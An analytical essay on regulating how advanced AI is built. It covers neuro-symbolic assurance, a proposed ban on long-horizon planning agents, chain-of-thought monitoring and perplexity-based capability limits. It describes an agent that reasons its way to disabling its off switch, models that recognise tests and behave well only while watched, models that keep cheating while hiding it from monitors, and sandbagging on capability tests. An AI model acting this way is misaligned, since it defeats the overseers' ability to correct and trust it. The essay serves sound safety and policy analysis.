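Neuro-symbolic systems combine learning and logic more closely than Simplex, which keeps them in separate components. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme to develop them called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). When it invited proposals, DARPA (2022) argued that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. The programme aims to produce hybrid algorithms that are robust, assured and "therefore trustworthy", according to DARPA's *ANSR* page.

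*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes how the research teams prepared for an interim evaluation. They trained and tested their systems on a simulated small drone. The simulation supplied camera images and depth maps to the learned parts, and mission goals and constraints to the symbolic parts. A government team was to test the systems and try to make them fail.

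DARPA does not appear to have published scores showing whether the hybrid drones were safer than purely learned ones. According to the page for Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a research project in the same field, the expected benefits "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". The National Academies were similarly cautious in 2025.

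Carchidi, writing for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, instead recommends that the US government coordinate about $1.5 billion of investment in safety-critical neuro-symbolic AI over five years, beginning with $200 million in the first. A working group would develop ways to measure such systems in realistic conditions, and a new research institute would receive $80 million to $100 million to study one area of application. None of his recommendations would require developers to use the technology.

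He also doubts that developers can make learned software safe by isolating it. He thinks an error-prone component threatens the whole system if the system needs its output, and contributes little otherwise. Simplex shows that this is too simple, because a learned controller can fly an aircraft well for hours while a monitor checks every command. The objection is much stronger against learned perception, because a monitor that relies on a detector cannot easily check what the detector missed.

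Carchidi accepts that neuro-symbolic AI could fail, and defends the spending as a hedge in case machine learning alone never becomes reliable enough. That is a good reason to fund research, but not to require a particular method. If the government funds a technique that fails, it loses some money, but other developers are still free to try something else. A requirement would have forced every manufacturer to build the failed technique into its machines.

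## Whether some ways of building general-purpose AI should be ruled out

A regulator can restrict a driverless car to certain streets and compare its record with that of human drivers. But people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose AI model, so testers cannot draw a representative sample of them.

There is also no agreed measure of how much failure is acceptable. If a model gives useful help with a biological weapon once in ten million conversations, and has 100 million conversations a day, it gives such help ten times a day. The failure rate does not show how bad this is, because that depends on who asked and what they could have learned elsewhere.

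Safety rules can hardly require symbolic software, because no symbolic system can do what general-purpose models do. Developers mostly choose between ways of training a neural network. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on a set of tasks. Leading models go through both, so proposals to rule out a method concern how developers use reinforcement learning and whether people can read the reasoning that results.

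### A ban on capable long-term planners

The best-known proposal is *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell. The paper proposes forbidding developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and that ranks them by its estimate of how well each would serve a given goal over a long time horizon. This definition covers symbolic planners as well as learned ones, but not a network that only imitates people.

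The time horizon matters because an agent that receives rewards may gain by stopping people from withholding them. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day it works, and its operators have a 0.1% chance each day of switching it off for good. It could instead spend 30 days trying to disable the off switch, earning nothing during that time. The attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and if it fails, the agent never earns another point. Over *H* days, the agent earns on average about 1,000 × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.001*H*</sup>) points if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.9 × (*H* − 30) if it tries to disable it, or nothing if *H* is below 30.

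| Days the agent cares about | Obeying | Disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 365 | 306 | 302 |
| 3,650 | 974 | 3,258 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The reward for obeying levels off because the operators will eventually switch the agent off, while the reward for disabling the switch keeps growing. An agent with a short enough planning horizon therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

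In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen described a design for an agent that works in a sealed room with one person and maximizes only the reward it gets during the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect that reward. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses because it could not interact quickly with the outside world.

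Cohen's full argument for expecting a takeover depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do, and gather information whenever the benefit outweighs the downside. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its own reward would be worthwhile, and it must be able to test this easily. At least one course of action available to it must also succeed. Cohen concludes that an agent with these properties would probably escape human control, but does not claim that companies will build one.

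The least certain step is inferring a network's motive from its training. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scored well, which does not guarantee that the network will want the score. A network might instead value finished tasks, or some accidental feature of its training. This objection makes a takeover less certain, but a regulator can't use it to determine which motive a particular network has acquired.

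### A model that knows it is being tested

Cohen and colleagues expect tests of sufficiently capable agents to miss the danger. An agent given a real chance to escape may take it, and an agent that recognises a fake chance will behave well until its release. Cohen warns that researchers could publish years of successful results on weaker agents, and that these would all be irrelevant to the first agent that can recognise a test.

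This problem differs from the one with testing cars, where the tests are sound but cover too few miles. Let *q* be the chance that a dangerous model passes a given test. If a safe model always passes and the tests are independent, *n* passes in a row multiply the odds that the model is safe by 1/*q*<sup>*n*</sup>. If a dangerous model fails one test in a hundred on average, *q* is 0.99, and 300 passes multiply the odds by about 20. If the model recognises every test and behaves safely during it, *q* is 1, and even a million passes leave the odds unchanged.

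The premise therefore holds only for a model that reliably recognises tests. A failed test shows that a model is dangerous whether or not it can reliably recognise tests. The premise also concerns only behaviour. An inspector who could find a model's motives in its parameters would not need to trick it, but the circuits that Gao and colleagues traced were in very small models and performed simple tasks such as closing quotation marks.

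### Where the line would fall

The definition sets no threshold for "long" or "sufficiently capable", and a ban would need one. Cohen suggests that regulators list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources needed to produce them, perhaps with a limit on training computation. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he doesn't expect them to act much more competently than the people they imitate. He accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless agents, and perhaps some "magnificent" ones, but thinks governments should relax it once researchers can tell these from dangerous ones. Russell separately proposes making developers prove that a system is safe, but Cohen thinks nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence for the agents the ban covers.

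The exemption covers less than it once did. In 2024 Cohen called chatbots a "hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning, and thought their strength came from imitation. Since then, a large part of that strength has come from reinforcement learning. A ban that would have affected few products when Cohen and colleagues wrote might now cover the most useful ones, depending on whether a day-long programming task counts as having a long horizon.

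A limit on computation also works less well if AI can advance without larger pretraining runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that laws on advanced AI largely assume that progress comes from such runs, while companies are turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously rather than by computation.

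Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would likewise permit agents but limit how agentic they are. They divide agency into three measurable properties: how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. A "probe" would estimate each property from the activity inside the network. To turn a property down, software would add a correction to that activity:

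*h* ← *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of numbers representing the network's activity at one layer, *v* is the direction in which *h* changes when the property increases, and *α* sets the size and sign of the correction. Regulators could then set a low limit on agency for power stations and a higher one for research assistants, and insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

This limit would be more precise than a ban, and developers could train their models however they liked. But Boddy and Joseph present no experiment and acknowledge that their approach still needs testing. Developers also have a commercial reason to resist the limit, because agents must persist past obstacles to be useful for long tasks. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes the call for a ban seriously but only advises developers to be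 very cautious.

### AI that explains but does not act

A ban is easier to defend if people can get much of the benefit another way. Bengio's alternative is "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and a second weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help with research and check the actions that an AI agent proposes.

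For such a check, let *a* be the proposed action, *T* a theory and *D* the data. The probability of harm is:

*P*(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> *P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(harm | *a*, *T*)

Suppose one theory, with a probability of 90%, implies that the action is harmless. A second, with a probability of 9%, gives a 0.1% chance of harm, and a third, with a probability of 1%, gives a 50% chance. Weighted by these probabilities, the total chance of harm is about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the least likely theory. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would approve the action, while one that used the weighted total and had a limit of 0.1% would block it. Cohen has studied a more pessimistic rule that uses the worst case among all plausible theories, which here would give 50%.

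The plan's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the probabilities approach the correct ones as computing power grows. The guarantee does not show how large the error is in any system someone can build. Users could also turn a good forecaster into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answer. A rule requiring non-agentic models would have to cover that software too.

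Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. None of the leading models at the end of 2026 used the design. The 2025 paper presents the plan as a hedge, to be pursued alongside shorter-term work on the safety of existing systems. A hedge is worth funding, as neuro-symbolic research is, but a regulator could not yet require the design.

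A less ambitious proposal would keep today's language models but drop the training that makes them better at achieving goals. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that laboratories should rely on predicting text. It would still allow reinforcement learning that makes a model more helpful without greatly increasing its abilities, and would let developers combine several such models into larger systems. The industry was already moving toward reinforcement learning when the post appeared. About three months earlier, OpenAI had described its o1 model, which learned to reason that way.

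### Reasoning in readable text

Models such as o1 write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can monitor this text for signs of a harmful plan. Some researchers want developers to avoid designs that would end this monitoring, chiefly those in which a model passes lists of numbers instead of words from one step to the next.

Such a constraint would apply to training as well as design. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. A developer who wanted to keep the model's written reasoning informative would have to avoid training the model to make that reasoning look good. Even without such a penalty, heavy reinforcement learning can make the reasoning harder to read, because it rewards correct answers whether or not people can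 follow the steps.

The main drawback of requiring models to reason in words is limited bandwidth. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(200,000) = 17.6 bits with each token. An internal list of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits. No network uses all that capacity, but the difference gives developers a reason to have models reason in numbers instead. Early evidence on the benefit was mixed. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta reported in 2024 that a small model solved 97% of one set of logic problems when it reasoned in numbers, compared with 78% when it reasoned in text. On school mathematics, it scored 34% with numbers and 43% with text.

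The benefit of readable text is limited too, because a model may leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can still catch many dangerous plans, especially in tasks too complicated for the model to complete without writing anything down, but finding none does not show that the model is safe.

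In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, including Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a joint paper on the subject. It recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, and consider this when deciding how to train and release them. Google DeepMind's safety framework had already listed automatic monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a possible early safeguard. Neither document requires a company to give up a design whose reasoning people can't read.

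By November 2026, Pachocki expected the main methods of auditing models to degrade further and models to recognise more often when someone is testing them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a milestone in monitoring, such as "a successor to CoT [chain-of-thought] monitors". This would be a firmer commitment than the 2025 recommendation, but it would restrict how far development goes instead of forbidding an unreadable design.

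### Making the likely methods safe

In his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued instead that researchers should look for ways to make known AI techniques safe. Developers might build very powerful AI by extending these techniques, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence, and researchers can study them now. Christiano also wanted safe methods to be competitive. If a safer method produces a weaker system, some developers will use the more dangerous one, and the researchers' work will protect only those who chose caution. He later called what developers give up by choosing safety an "alignment tax".

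Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to the safety of advanced AI reasons similarly. It assumes that developers will keep building models the current way for now, and prioritizes safeguards they can quickly add to that approach. Boddy and Joseph also assume that companies will keep building agents.

Recent history supports the prediction. The hope that laboratories would stick to predicting text failed within months. The Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. A single company that gave up reinforcement learning in 2024 would probably have fallen behind without getting any other company to stop.

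The argument is weaker against a law, because a law also binds competitors. Developers could avoid it only by breaking it or moving abroad, and controls on computing hardware would make both harder. Cohen therefore wants treaties as well as national rules. Some industry leaders are willing to coordinate. Fortune (2026) reports that Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and its chief science officer Jared Kaplan signed a letter asking for government help to build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Christiano's approach also depends on someone finding a way to make the likely method safe. If nobody does, the method's competitiveness is a reason for a binding limit.

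### How a limit on perplexity could change the method

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits seem at first not to depend on how the AI is built. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The measure of capability came from Pachocki (2026), who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by how well they predict text.

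Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Lower log-perplexity is better. Developers also call it pretraining loss, because pretraining works by reducing it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when it reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data. With natural logarithms, a model at that level is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

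OpenAI published its figures for 13 models, measured on computer code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. This acceleration supports Pachocki's worry about speed. But Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining.

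Kaplan's reply on 4 December makes this point using Anthropic's own capability scores, as reported by 凤凰网. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, while allowing o3.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, laboratories can game it, and a limit on pretraining alone would lead them to "scale up RL instead", which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these drawbacks in full in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning (RL) environments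 contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网.

Like the duty to explain a refused loan, the limit makes one technique harder to use than another without naming either. It blocks only one of the two ways a company can improve a model, so it would push developers towards the other, which is the kind of training that Cohen and colleagues most want to restrict. That training can also make a chain of thought less readable, so a limit meant to give monitoring time to catch up could make monitoring harder.

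The size of this effect is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity before further training, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies that could improve their models only through later training would put more effort into that training.

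A developer can game a perplexity limit by making its model's perplexity worse on purpose. Suppose a company submits a version of its model in which 10% of each prediction is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. This multiplies the probability of the right token by about 0.9 and raises log-perplexity by up to −ln 0.9 = 0.105, the equivalent of eight months' progress at the recent rate. The model's first choice of token never changes, so it has lost no ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example, a model that never writes the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. They think auditors would notice such tricks but might have trouble deciding whether an unusual training objective was a trick.

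Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 1,000 units, the one that splits it into 1,300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.77, and the one that splits it into 1,700 has 0.59. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and testing every company's models on the same text, would easily fix this.

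Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, because it would slow development and give companies a standard to improve. They worry more about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. If the limit ended or someone broke it, capability could jump. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

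Kaplan would track three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would give companies no reason to replace pretraining with reinforcement learning. But it would depend on tests of finished models, and a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly. Loss is probably less vulnerable to this deception, because developers measure it before the model has learned to pursue rewards. A regulator would therefore need both measures, taken by an outside auditor.
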